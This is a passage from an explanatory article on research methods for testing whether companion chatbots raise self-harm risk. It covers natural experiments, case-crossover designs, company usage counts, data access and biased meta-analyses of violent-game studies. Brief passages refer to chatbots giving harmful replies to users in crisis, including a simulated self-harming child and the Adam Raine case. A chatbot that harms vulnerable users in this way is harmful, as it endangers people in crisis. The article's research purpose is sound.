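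Two further results suggest that imitation plays a part. Deaths by the same method as the celebrity's rose by 30%, which a general decline in public mood would not explain. Ordinary reporting on suicide made no clear difference, with a change of 0.2% for each additional article (−0.3% to 0.8%). The 13% estimate may be somewhat too high, because the results varied widely between studies and showed signs of publication bias.

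Daily records help with the timing problem in the research on *13 Reasons Why*. Using South Korean data from 2005 to 2018, *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found that suicides rose by 16.4% within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide. Slow trends in the economy or in family life can't produce an overnight jump. People reacted more strongly when the celebrity was of their own sex.

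Studies of news about celebrity suicides have come closer than other media research to showing an effect on suicide itself, after decades of media violence studies that used noise blasts and questionnaires. They make it more believable that words on a screen could influence someone in crisis. But a celebrity's death is a real event, and almost everyone hears the same news about it at the same time, whereas chatbot conversations are private and all different, and some may discourage suicide.

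### The year before and after a first Reddit post

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* is the most ambitious attempt so far to use these methods on companion chatbots. The researchers identified Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a forum for Replika users. They used the date of each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the starting point, and collected everything that person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

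The researchers compared Replika users with three other groups, one that posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, one that posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and one that posted about neither. They matched people who had written about similar things, posted equally often and shown similar signs of distress beforehand. This left 1,984 Replika users and about 5,700 to 6,800 people in each comparison group. They then used software to estimate how many of these people's posts expressed suicidal thoughts, loneliness and other states of mind.

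The share of posts that the software classed as suicidal rose 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. Language that suggested loneliness or depression also increased. More encouragingly, Replika users wrote more about other people. They also expressed more grief, which the researchers thought might mean the chatbot was helping them work through it. Results for anxiety depended on the comparison group and the method.

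*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* calls this a quasi-experiment, but people choose when to write a first post, so it is not an outside event. A man whose girlfriend leaves him might download Replika, join the forum and write about his loneliness in the same week, all because of the breakup. The researchers checked that the groups had followed similar trends over the previous year, but smoothed year-long curves could easily hide a crisis in the last few days. Matching can't fix this either, because the man might have looked exactly like his matches until the breakup.

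We also can't tell from the date when someone began using Replika, because many people use an app for months before they discuss it in public. The researchers searched for posts from January 2023 onwards, and in February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, which drove many upset users to the forums. For some of the 1,984, the "start" may therefore be the day they felt they had lost their companion.

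A simpler problem with the outcome is that the year after the starting date includes posts in the Replika forums, while the year before, by definition, includes none. Someone who writes there that they talk to Replika because they are lonely raises the second year's loneliness score, even if they were just as lonely in the first. The software classified about 90% of test posts correctly, so a change in what people post about might well produce a difference of one percentage point.

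The researchers say the study can't establish causation, partly because of unmeasured life events. In *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, their colleague Talayeh Aledavood adds that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

### Bans, withdrawals and outages

Several real outside events have now changed people's access to chatbots. None is ideal.

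| Event | Who is affected | Comparison group | Likely substitutes | Does it test the effect of starting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI's age limit, November 2025 | Users under 18 | Users aged 18 and 19 | Other companion apps, ChatGPT, an account with a false age | At first only stopping; in later years also never starting |
| GPT-4o withdrawals, August 2025 and February 2026 | People attached to that model | Free or paying users in August; users of other models in February | Newer ChatGPT models | No, it tests a change of model |
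| Replika's changes, February and March 2023 | Users with romantic or sexual companions | Users who treated Replika as a friend | Other companion apps | No, it tests the loss of a feature |
| Outages | Anyone who wants the chatbot at that hour | The same hours in other weeks | A rival chatbot, a friend, waiting | No, it tests a few hours' absence |
| State laws | Users in one state | Users in states with later laws or none | The same chatbot with more safeguards | Only if the law bans access |

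In October 2025, after lawsuits and public pressure, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chat. It limited their chat time for a few weeks, then ended open-ended chat for them in late November. As in the invented example, 18- and 19-year-olds are a good comparison group for 16- and 17-year-olds, though many 18-year-olds are also leaving school or home. But OpenAI had introduced parental controls for ChatGPT two months before the ban took full effect. Those controls affect under-18s and not adults, so subtracting the older group's change from the younger group's would not remove their effect.

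National statistics are unlikely to show the ban's effect. Suppose 3% of teenagers used Character.AI, and this raised their yearly risk of self-harm from 1% to 1.5%. The rate among all teenagers would be 1.015% before the ban and 1% afterwards, a relative fall of about 1.5%. A celebrity's death can raise the national rate by 13% because news of it reaches nearly everyone. To detect the ban's effect, researchers would need to know which teenagers had been using the app.

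In its first few months, the ban tests only what happens when existing users lose a chatbot, which may not be the reverse of what happens when people start using one. Over several years, the ban would also stop many younger teenagers from ever starting. Researchers could then compare 14-year-olds before and after the ban. That comparison is much closer to the question parents ask, but other chatbots and much else will have changed by then.

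The withdrawals of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users found unusually warm, involved far more people. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying customers after protests, and withdrew it again in February 2026. For a while, only paying users could return to the old model. Paying users probably use ChatGPT more and are more attached to it, but a difference-in-differences analysis can account for that if outcomes in the two groups were following similar trends beforehand.

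People who lost access to GPT-4o could still use ChatGPT. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations with GPT-4o and two later models, and used an automated system to score 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Empathy scores hardly differed, although users had complained that the newer models were cold. The average score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. When replying to early messages from a simulated child who had self-harmed, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

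The withdrawals took away a chatbot users were fond of and gave them one that was probably better at noticing danger and somewhat worse at holding back advice. If self-harm rose or fell afterwards, nobody could tell which of these changes was responsible. The comparison would still help OpenAI decide how to retire its next popular model.

Replika's changes in 2023 have an advantage over the others because the company reversed them for some users. It removed erotic role-play in February and restored it in March for people who had joined before the change. If losing the feature caused distress, the distress should have risen in February and eased after March only among those who got it back. An unrelated event would be unlikely to produce the same pattern. Julian De Freitas and colleagues used the removal as a natural experiment and found that users felt their companion had become someone else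 and mourned the old one. They studied loss and attachment, so we can't tell from their results whether anyone harmed themselves, or whether users would have been better off if they had never used Replika.

Outages are short, but there are many of them, so researchers could average over dozens of events, as Dahl and DellaVigna did with films. Most outages have nothing to do with users' moods, but some happen because unusually many people are online, perhaps after shocking news, and researchers should leave those out. An outage at 2 a.m. in New York also affects people in London at 7 a.m., when fewer are likely to be lying awake in despair.

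Crisis lines might have the most precisely timed records, but these would be hard to interpret. If calls rise during an outage, the outage may have upset people, or people who would otherwise have confided in a chatbot may have called a trained listener instead, which would be good news. Studying an outage would also tell researchers little about harm that builds up over weeks.

Users find ways around longer interruptions. Italy's data protection authority caused ChatGPT to go offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools for evading blocks. People in love with a chatbot would probably try at least as hard as programmers to regain access.

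The largest closure so far took place in China in 2026. The OECD's *Chinese AI Companions Shut Down, Users Experience Emotional Distress* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion services to comply with new rules, and that many users were distressed. Users of companion apps that stayed open might serve as a comparison group. But ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* reports that ByteDance was steering its former users to another of its apps, which offers AI characters and stories. For users who switched, the closure was more a change of companion than a loss of one.

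### Laws with different start dates

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots at different times. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. Researchers could compare the change in self-harm in each state with the change over the same months in states that had no such law yet. Using several states whose laws took effect on different dates would make the results less sensitive to whatever else happened in one place in one month.

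Comparing states works only if the chatbots differ between them. A company may find it easier to add the same safeguards nationwide, and then users in Texas would get California's protection on the same day. The comparison would show no difference even if the safeguards saved lives. Before looking at health records, researchers should therefore send the same test messages from several states and check whether the replies differ.

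A state may also pass a law in response to an unusually bad year for teenage suicide, and the rate would then probably fall the next year even without the law. Researchers can check whether the rate jumped just before the law passed. They should also avoid comparing a state that has just passed a law with states whose own laws are still taking effect. If California's safeguards reduce self-harm gradually, comparing California with a state that passes a law in 2027 would make the newer law look less effective than it is.

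Studying a law that requires safeguards would test those safeguards, as a company's own trial would. Studying a ban for children would come closer to testing the effect of access, but many chatbots would still be available. Bernstein (2026) points out in *From Bans to Recalls* that the proposed bans cover only AI designed to simulate human companionship. A 15-year-old who can no longer talk to a character on a companion app could still confide in a general assistant. Comparing states would then show whether specialised companions are more dangerous than general assistants such as ChatGPT. That could matter a great deal to legislators, but it would not show whether either is more dangerous than no chatbot.

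From July 2027, California will require chatbot companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures will be public and easy to compare, but a chatbot that gets better at detecting despair will make more referrals even if self-harm falls.

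## Comparing people with themselves: usage records, hospital records and timing

Trials and follow-up studies begin with people who might use a chatbot and track how many harm themselves. Few do, so these studies need thousands of participants. Researchers can use hundreds instead if they begin with people who have already harmed themselves and examine what those people did beforehand.

### Case-control studies

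In a case-control study, researchers compare people who have had the outcome (the cases) with people from the same population who have not (the controls), to see how many in each group had been exposed to the suspected cause. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill used this method in 1950 to link smoking with lung cancer, comparing 709 patients who had the disease with 709 who did not.

Suppose that 60 of 300 teenagers treated in hospital for self-harm had used a companion chatbot in the previous month, compared with 30 of 300 other teenagers of the same age and sex from the same area. The odds of having used one are 60 to 240 among the cases and 30 to 270 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. When an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so users harmed themselves a little more than twice as often as non-users. If 1%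 of non-users harm themselves each year, a year-long follow-up study would need about 3,200 teenagers to have a good chance of detecting a difference this large, while a case-control study would need about 400.

Confounding is as much of a problem as before, because more of the cases than the controls will have been depressed. Case-control studies can also go wrong if they rely on memory. Bereaved parents will often have searched their child's phone for an explanation, while the parents of the controls will not, so asking parents would uncover more chatbot use among the cases even if both groups had used chatbots equally. Since most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody, the company's logs would be a much better source.

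### Using each person as their own control

In 1991 the epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure proposed the case-crossover study, which needs no separate control group. It works like this:

1. Find people who had the event, and establish when it happened.
2. Choose a period just before the event, such as the preceding 24 hours, and an earlier period of the same length, such as the same 24 hours a week before.
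3. Look up whether each person was exposed in each period.
4. Divide the number exposed only in the later period by the number exposed only in the earlier one. The result is the odds ratio.

Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani used the method in 1997 to study 699 drivers in Toronto who owned mobile phones and had been in a collision. Phone records showed that 157 had used the phone in the ten minutes before the crash but not at the same time the day before, while 24 had done the reverse, a ratio of 6.5. After allowing for the fact that some drivers had not been driving at that time the day before, the researchers estimated that using the phone made a collision about four times as likely.

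A study of chatbots could use the same kind of records. Here is an invented example with 400 people who attempted suicide:

| | Used a companion chatbot on the comparison day | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used one in the day before the attempt | 100 | 60 |
| Did not | 30 | 210 |

The odds ratio is 60 / 30 = 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 3.1. A difficult childhood, an impulsive temperament or ten years of depression can't explain this result, even if nobody measured them, because each person had the same childhood, temperament and history on both days. Columbia Public Health's *Case-Crossover Study Design* points out that the method can also show whether the effect is stronger in some people than in others. For example, researchers could calculate the ratio separately for people who had harmed themselves before.

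The 100 people who used the chatbot on both days don't affect the ratio. Many of them will be daily users, so the study provides little evidence about the most attached users. Maclure and Mittleman (2000), in *Should We Use a Case-Crossover Design?*, concluded from the first decade of such studies that the method works best when exposure is intermittent, its effect is immediate and brief, and the outcome is abrupt. A suicide attempt is abrupt, but a nightly conversation is not very intermittent, and its effect may build up over weeks. For daily users, researchers could compare something that varies, such as hours of use or whether a conversation turned to the subject of death.

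The choice of comparison day matters too. Chatbot use has been growing, so people are more likely to have used one this week than a month ago, even if nothing is wrong. Researchers can estimate the effect of this growth from people who did not harm themselves. If 36 of them used a chatbot only on the later day and 30 only on the earlier day, their ratio is 1.2. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives about 1.7.

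### Following the same people for longer

Paddy Farrington developed the self-controlled case series in the 1990s to study the safety of vaccines. Like the case-crossover study, it includes only people who had the event, but it covers months or years of each person's life. Researchers divide that time into periods with and without exposure and compare how often the event occurred in each, allowing for age and season.

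Suppose researchers find 200 people who had a first recorded episode of self-harm and started using a companion chatbot within the same two-year period.

| Period | Months, all 200 people together | Episodes | Episodes per 100 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The month before first use | 200 | 20 | 10.0 |
| While using the chatbot | 1,200 | 80 | 6.7 |
| All other months | 3,400 | 100 | 2.9 |

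People harmed themselves more than twice as often while using the chatbot as in ordinary months. But they did so even more often in the month before they started, when the chatbot could not have been the cause. Many of them probably turned to it during a crisis that had already begun.

In 2017, Kenneth Man and colleagues found this pattern in 154 young people in Hong Kong who had taken methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had attempted suicide. Attempts were 6.6 times as frequent in the 90 days before treatment as in ordinary periods, and 3.9 times as frequent in the first 90 days of treatment. After that, the rate was close to normal. Without the data from before treatment, researchers might have concluded that the drug caused the increase.

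The basic case series assumes that the event does not change later exposure. That is doubtful here, because parents may delete the app after a suicide attempt. Chatbot use would then end soon after the attempt, making the rate of attempts during use look too high. Death also ends exposure, so the basic method does not suit studies of suicide. The case-crossover study avoids this problem by looking only at the time before the event.

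### When the crisis comes first

Like the random-intercept model, neither method removes confounding by things that change over time. If a breakup leads a man to talk to a chatbot and then to attempt suicide, he would be one of the 60 in the table whether the chatbot harmed him, made no difference or nearly talked him out of it.

Researchers can use a negative control, which is something else that people in crisis do more often but that shouldn't itself lead to an attempt, such as looking for help on an ordinary search engine. Suppose that among the same 400 people, 56 searched for help only in the day before the attempt and 28 only on the comparison day, which also gives a ratio of 2. The association with chatbot use would then be no stronger than the association with searching for help, and the crisis alone could account for the original result.

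A harmful chatbot would produce different numbers, and so would a protective one:

| | Chatbot use: only before the attempt / only on the comparison day | Searches for help: only before / only on the comparison day | First ratio divided by second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | 60 / 30 = 2 | 56 / 28 = 2 | 1 |
| Harmful chatbot | 90 / 30 = 3 | 56 / 28 = 2 | 1.5 |
| Protective chatbot | 36 / 30 = 1.2 | 56 / 28 = 2 | 0.6 |

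In the last row, some people who talked to the chatbot in a crisis never made an attempt, so they are missing from the data.

Dividing one uncertain ratio by another gives a very uncertain result. For the harmful chatbot, the 95% interval around 1.5 runs from about 0.8 to 2.8. Researchers would need roughly five times as many people, or about 2,000, to have a good chance of detecting an excess of that size.

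The comparison also depends on whether people in crisis use search engines and chatbots in similar circumstances. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. Those more willing to use a chatbot were also more willing to use anonymous online sources, but not more willing to turn to friends, family or professionals as a whole. This supports using searches as the control. But people with severe anxiety were more willing to use chatbots and not more willing to use other sources. If the worst crises lead people to chatbots rather than searches, self-harm would be more common after chatbot use than after searches even if the chatbot were harmless. The study can't settle either point because it was small and asked about intentions instead of actions.

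Using a search engine may also affect the risk of self-harm. If searches and chatbots raised the risk equally, the comparison would hide the harm from both. If searches lowered the risk by leading people to a crisis line, a chatbot with no effect would look dangerous. Many search engines now put an AI-written answer at the top of the page, so a search can itself be a brief encounter with a chatbot. It would be sensible to use several controls, such as messages to friends or late-night video watching.

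Researchers can also use an outcome as a negative control. Talking to a chatbot shouldn't cause appendicitis. If the records showed extra chatbot use in the day before appendicitis began, something would be wrong with the records or the choice of days.

### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

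E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, this gives 2 + √2 = 3.41. A hidden factor, such as a sudden crisis, could explain the whole result if it were 3.41 times as common when people used the chatbot as when they did not, and if it made self-harm 3.41 times as likely. If one of these links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. For the lower end of the interval in the example, 1.3, the E-value is only about 1.9.

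An acute crisis could be a strong enough confounder to explain a ratio of 2, even though the E-value is 3.41. If a crisis made a suicide attempt 20 times as likely, it would need to be only 2.1 times as common on days with chatbot use to produce a false ratio of 2, and that is easy to believe. An early study of smoking and lung cancer found a risk ratio of about 10.7, which has an E-value of about 21, and a hidden factor that strong is much harder to imagine.

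Finding more self-harm among heavier chatbot users would do little to rule out a crisis as the cause. A worse crisis could lead both to longer conversations and to a greater risk of self-harm, so we would expect the heaviest users to be in most danger even if chatbots were harmless. Smoking is different, because the higher rate of lung cancer among heavier smokers is good evidence that smoking causes the disease.

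Precise timing is more useful. If someone starts searching for help on Monday and first opens the chatbot on Wednesday, the crisis came first, though the chatbot may still have made it worse. Researchers could also take people who began a conversation with similar messages about suicide and check whether those who got a bad reply harmed themselves more often over the next day than those who got a good one. The difficulty is finding people who got different replies for reasons unrelated to how desperate they were.

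### The same crisis, a different model

Updates to a chatbot are one such reason. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a GPT-5 update raised the share of acceptable replies from 77% to 91% in a test of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports a larger improvement in a test of longer conversations, from 56% for an older model to 86% for a newer one.

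Users in crisis did not choose the dates of these updates, so researchers could compare people who first mentioned suicidal plans in the weeks before an update with people who first mentioned them in the weeks after it. They could then count how many people in each group went to hospital within a month. A quiet update is unlikely to upset people by itself, unlike the withdrawal of a popular model.

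The difference would probably be small. Suppose 2% of these users attempt suicide within a month, and a bad reply adds one percentage point to a person's risk. Cutting bad replies from 23% to 9% would then lower the rate from 2% to 1.86%. Detecting this would take about 150,000 people before the update and as many after it. Few organisations could study that many, but OpenAI probably could, since it estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

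Researchers would have to group people by date rather than by the model that answered them. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the people in most danger may get the safest replies. Comparing models could then make the safest one look dangerous, just as intensive care units can look dangerous because they have more deaths than other wards.

Some safeguards create a natural comparison. Anthropic uses a small AI model to scan conversations, and shows a banner with details of crisis services when the model detects possible suicidal thoughts. If the model gives each conversation a score and the banner appears above a cut-off, people just above the cut-off should be about as distressed as people just below it. Any later difference between the two groups would probably be due to the banner.

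Safeguards that users choose are harder to study. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact in ChatGPT. People who have someone to name are probably less isolated than people who don't, so they might harm themselves less even if ChatGPT never alerted anyone.

### What company counts can show

When OpenAI published the 0.15% estimate in October 2025, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the estimate to 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people are in more than one of these groups.

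OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers a lot, and that it has to accept some false alarms from its system. Suppose, as an invented example, that 400,000 of 800 million users are planning suicide, and that the system detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 360,000 people correctly and about 800,000 wrongly. Together they would make up about 0.15% of users, although the true figure is 0.05%. The system could also miss many people who never mention their plans. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

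Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT had made anyone suicidal. In a US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan during 2023. If the same share of ChatGPT users made plans and mentioned them to it in five or six different weeks of the year, about 0.15% of users would mention one in an average week. OpenAI could easily get its figure if the chatbot were harmless, if it drove some users to despair, or if it saved lives because people could tell it what they told nobody else.

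Changes in the count are just as ambiguous. By September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, so the same 0.15% would be 1.8 million people. The percentage might also rise because users were more distressed, because they trusted ChatGPT more, or because OpenAI got better at identifying these users. Knowing how many of them were already suicidal in their first conversations would be more informative, though some would only have mentioned it once they felt comfortable.

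A company also can't reliably tell from a conversation who will attempt suicide. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, based partly on a workshop with AI companies and clinicians in March 2026, notes that any such assessment predicts real-world self-harm poorly. Researchers need sources other than the chatbot to find out what happened to these users.

### Connecting the records

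A researcher needs company records of when people used a chatbot and what they wrote, and records from hospitals and death registries of who harmed themselves and when. The times should be accurate to the hour if possible, so that the researcher doesn't count a conversation that took place after an attempt as one that came before it.

A third party that both sides trust could match the records, perhaps by email address or phone number, then remove the names and let researchers analyse the result on a secure computer. Removing names may not be enough, because the date and place of a suicide can identify the person. Also, if people learn that their conversations might be matched with medical records, some may stop confiding in chatbots, including a few who have nobody else to tell.

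Asking for consent is fairer but reintroduces selection bias. Hospital staff could invite patients who have recovered from a suicide attempt to share their chat history, which ChatGPT lets users download. A case-crossover study could use these records from a few hundred patients, without the company's help. But patients who had talked to a chatbot the night before their attempt might be especially keen to take part, or especially ashamed, and either would bias the result. The researchers should therefore invite patients to a study of phone use in general, and ask for their searches and messages as well.

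This would miss everyone who died, unless their relatives could open the accounts and agreed to share them. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, points out that the public knows what ChatGPT wrote to 16-year-old Adam Raine only because his family went looking and his parents then sued OpenAI. Researchers have studied the logs of a few living users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. It had no comparison group.

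### Who has access by late 2026

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders study its data. Its *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, each analysed about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams saw only the categories and percentages. They could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic.

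None of the three studies was about self-harm. The Oxford team found that people tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer, but Claude's warmth could have been a cause or a result of their mood. The METR team's data came from the weeks before and after a new model's release, as a comparison of safeguards would require. But nobody could match percentages of conversations with hospital records, so this arrangement would not support any of the studies of individuals described above. Anthropic also requires Claude's users to be adults. It has not decided how far to expand the programme.

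No law appears to give researchers access to chatbot conversation logs. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but it did not yet cover chatbot providers when Tech Policy Press published *We need a new kind of research for the AI generation*. American states considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and passed 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). The New York and California laws described earlier don't provide this access. Social media is a discouraging precedent. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes how platforms have restricted researchers' access, charged for it or ended it, and how some no longer allow researchers to share data even for peer review.

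A new research group might be able to negotiate access to users' conversations. In February 2026, the psychologists Mitch Prinstein and Zak Stein and several campaign groups launched the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, which has since dropped "Harms" from its name. At its first conference, in October, participants agreed on seven research priorities, the first of which covers crises and deaths. SmarterArticles reports that they also plan shared research infrastructure and coordination with industry. The coalition does not appear to have announced an access agreement with any company.

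Some of the research its members favour would not need one. In written answers to US senators, Prinstein (2025) suggested comparing how teenagers handle a disagreement with a person and with an agreeable chatbot, and testing the advice chatbots give about psychological symptoms. Both would be useful, but the first would measure a proxy for self-harm, and the second would audit the chatbots' advice rather than measure its effect on users.

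The coalition is collecting accounts from adults who have noticed significant changes in themselves or someone they know after prolonged use of AI, according to Fairplay (2026), one of the campaign groups involved. The accounts are anonymous, so nobody can match them with medical records. People who noticed no change also have no reason to write in. If contributors consented, the coalition could also collect the date of any crisis and their chat and search histories from the day before it and the same day a week earlier. With enough contributors, it could run a case-crossover study itself.

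## Combining studies when the published record is biased

Few chatbot studies so far are large enough to be conclusive on their own, so researchers will want to combine them. In a meta-analysis, they average the results of many studies and give the more precise ones more weight. Suppose one experiment with 40 people finds a d of 0.6 and another with 400 people finds 0.1. The second gets about ten times the weight, so the average is (0.6 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.15.

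Averaging many studies reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't remove a flaw that they all share. The average is also misleading if published studies differ from unpublished ones. Journals prefer positive results, and researchers often don't write up other results. This publication bias makes the published average too high.

### A moderate effect from nothing

Suppose that violent games have no effect on aggression. Many teams test this with 50 people in each group, and journals print only statistically significant results that show more aggression. With groups of this size the standard error of d is 0.2, so a result must exceed 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39 to get into print. By luck, one study in 40 will. The average published d is then

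0.2 × 0.0584 / 0.025 = 0.47,

where 0.0584 is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.96 and 0.025 is the share of the curve beyond that point. This corresponds to an r of about 0.23. Anyone reading the journals would find a moderate effect that had never failed to replicate.

Bias this extreme is unlikely to create a whole literature by itself, because if one experiment in 40 gave a publishable result, 20 published studies would require about 800 experiments. But researchers can also try several ways of scoring noise blasts and report the one that gives a publishable result. If that raised the chance of such a result to one in eight, 160 experiments would be enough.

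### Funnel plots and a correction

A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its effect size on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies sit close together at the top, and small ones spread out below them. Without bias, the dots should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the funnel's lower corners will be empty.

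One way to correct for this is the precision-effect test, or PET. Researchers fit a straight line relating effect size to standard error, then extend it to a standard error of zero, as if a study had infinitely many participants. The table shows PET applied to two invented literatures in which journals publish only significant positive results. Within each literature, there are equal numbers of published studies of each size.

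| People in each group | Average published d if the true effect is 0 | Average published d if the true effect is 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| PET estimate | 0.00 | 0.30 |

PET gets the first case exactly right but underestimates the effect in the second. It can also go wrong if small studies really have larger effects, perhaps because their experimenters supervise participants more closely. The funnel plot would then be lopsided even if every study had been published, and PET would remove a real effect.

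A symmetrical funnel plot can also mislead. In the example of the thrill-seeking children, a stable trait produced a false cross-lagged coefficient of 0.083. The estimates from a hundred such studies would cluster symmetrically around 0.083, so neither the funnel plot nor PET would reveal the error.

### Anderson's meta-analysis and its critics

By 2010 researchers had published several meta-analyses of violent games. The largest up to then was *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), by Craig Anderson and seven colleagues, which drew on 136 papers and about 130,000 participants. In the studies the team considered best, the correlation (r) between violent games and aggressive behaviour was 0.21 in experiments, 0.26 in one-off surveys and 0.20 in follow-up studies. The team called violent games "a causal risk factor" for aggression and found little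 sign of publication bias. Rowell Huesmann, whose television studies appeared earlier, published a comment titled "Nailing the coffin shut on doubts that violent video games stimulate aggression".

Ferguson and Kilburn (2010) raised further doubts in *Much Ado About Nothing*, published in the same issue of the journal. They objected that many of the studies had little to do with serious aggression and that the unpublished ones seemed to be a biased selection. They also complained that Anderson's team had relied on raw correlations when better-controlled estimates were available. They considered even the final estimate, which they gave as r = 0.15, weak.

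In 2015, Ferguson published *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children*, a meta-analysis of 101 studies of children and adolescents. It used estimates that controlled for other factors where possible, and found an r of 0.06 for aggression, which Ferguson considered minimal.

Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalysed Anderson's data. Anderson's team had checked for publication bias with trim-and-fill, a method that adds imaginary studies to make a lopsided funnel symmetrical and often corrects too little. Hilgard (2016), in *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments*, reported that newer methods, including PET, gave much smaller effects. In the full paper, published in 2017, the estimate for aggressive behaviour in experiments fell from 0.21 to between 0.02 and 0.15. The bias looked worst among the experiments that Anderson's team had rated best.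 The correlations in one-off surveys held up, but such surveys can't establish cause.

Sven Kepes, Brad Bushman and Anderson replied with their own corrections. They accepted that selective publishing had distorted the evidence, but thought it had inflated the effect only modestly. Hilgard answered that several of their methods were known to correct too little. No correction is clearly the right one, so the range from 0.02 to 0.15 is a fair measure of how little the experiments had established.

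Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021), in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, also defend the link by pointing out that some studies will fail to find an effect that is not large. That is correct, but it also makes an unbroken run of significant results suspicious. If the true r were 0.15, an experiment with 140 people would reach significance only about four times in ten. Four out of five of the experiments that Anderson's team rated best had fewer than 140 people, yet nearly all of them were significant.

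### The same numbers, opposite conclusions

Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) wrote *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* to answer sceptics. According to Scientific American, Hull was tired of reading criticisms of the research that he thought were untrue. They therefore included only follow-up studies that measured physical aggression and controlled for how aggressive the children were at the start. Across 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants, the average coefficient was 0.106, or 0.078 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.102) with every available control. They found no sign of publication bias.

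Two years later, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) used nearly the same criteria, with a plan published in advance, and added newer studies and some that Prescott's team had missed. In 28 samples with about 21,000 young people, it found an average of 0.059 (0.034 to 0.084) and no publication bias either.

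| Meta-analysis | What it combined | Estimated r or coefficient | Its authors' conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderson and colleagues, 2010 | Experiments, surveys and follow-up studies | 0.20 to 0.26 | Violent games cause aggression |
| Ferguson, 2015 | Studies of children and adolescents | 0.06 | Minimal influence |
| Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder, 2017 | Anderson's experiments on aggressive behaviour | 0.02 to 0.15 | The short-term effect was overstated |
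| Prescott and colleagues | 24 follow-up studies | 0.08 with all controls | Violent games are linked to later aggression |
| Drummond and colleagues | 28 follow-up samples | 0.06 | No meaningful long-term link |

The last two estimates are almost the same, and their intervals mostly overlap. Drummond and colleagues describe the fall from 0.078 to 0.059 as a 43% reduction in the variation explained, but in absolute terms the variation explained fell only from 0.6% to 0.35%. The two teams disagreed about how to interpret an estimate of this size.

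Both results are below the 0.083 from the thrill-seeking example, so a stable trait could produce them without any effect of games. This doesn't show that one did, because real samples have different correlations from the example.

### Which studies are good?

Anderson's team found larger effects in the experiments it considered better, while Drummond and colleagues, who judged quality differently, found smaller effects in the better follow-up studies. One of the things Anderson's team checked was whether the comparison game had little violence. *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses* notes that this takes judgement, because researchers define violent games differently.

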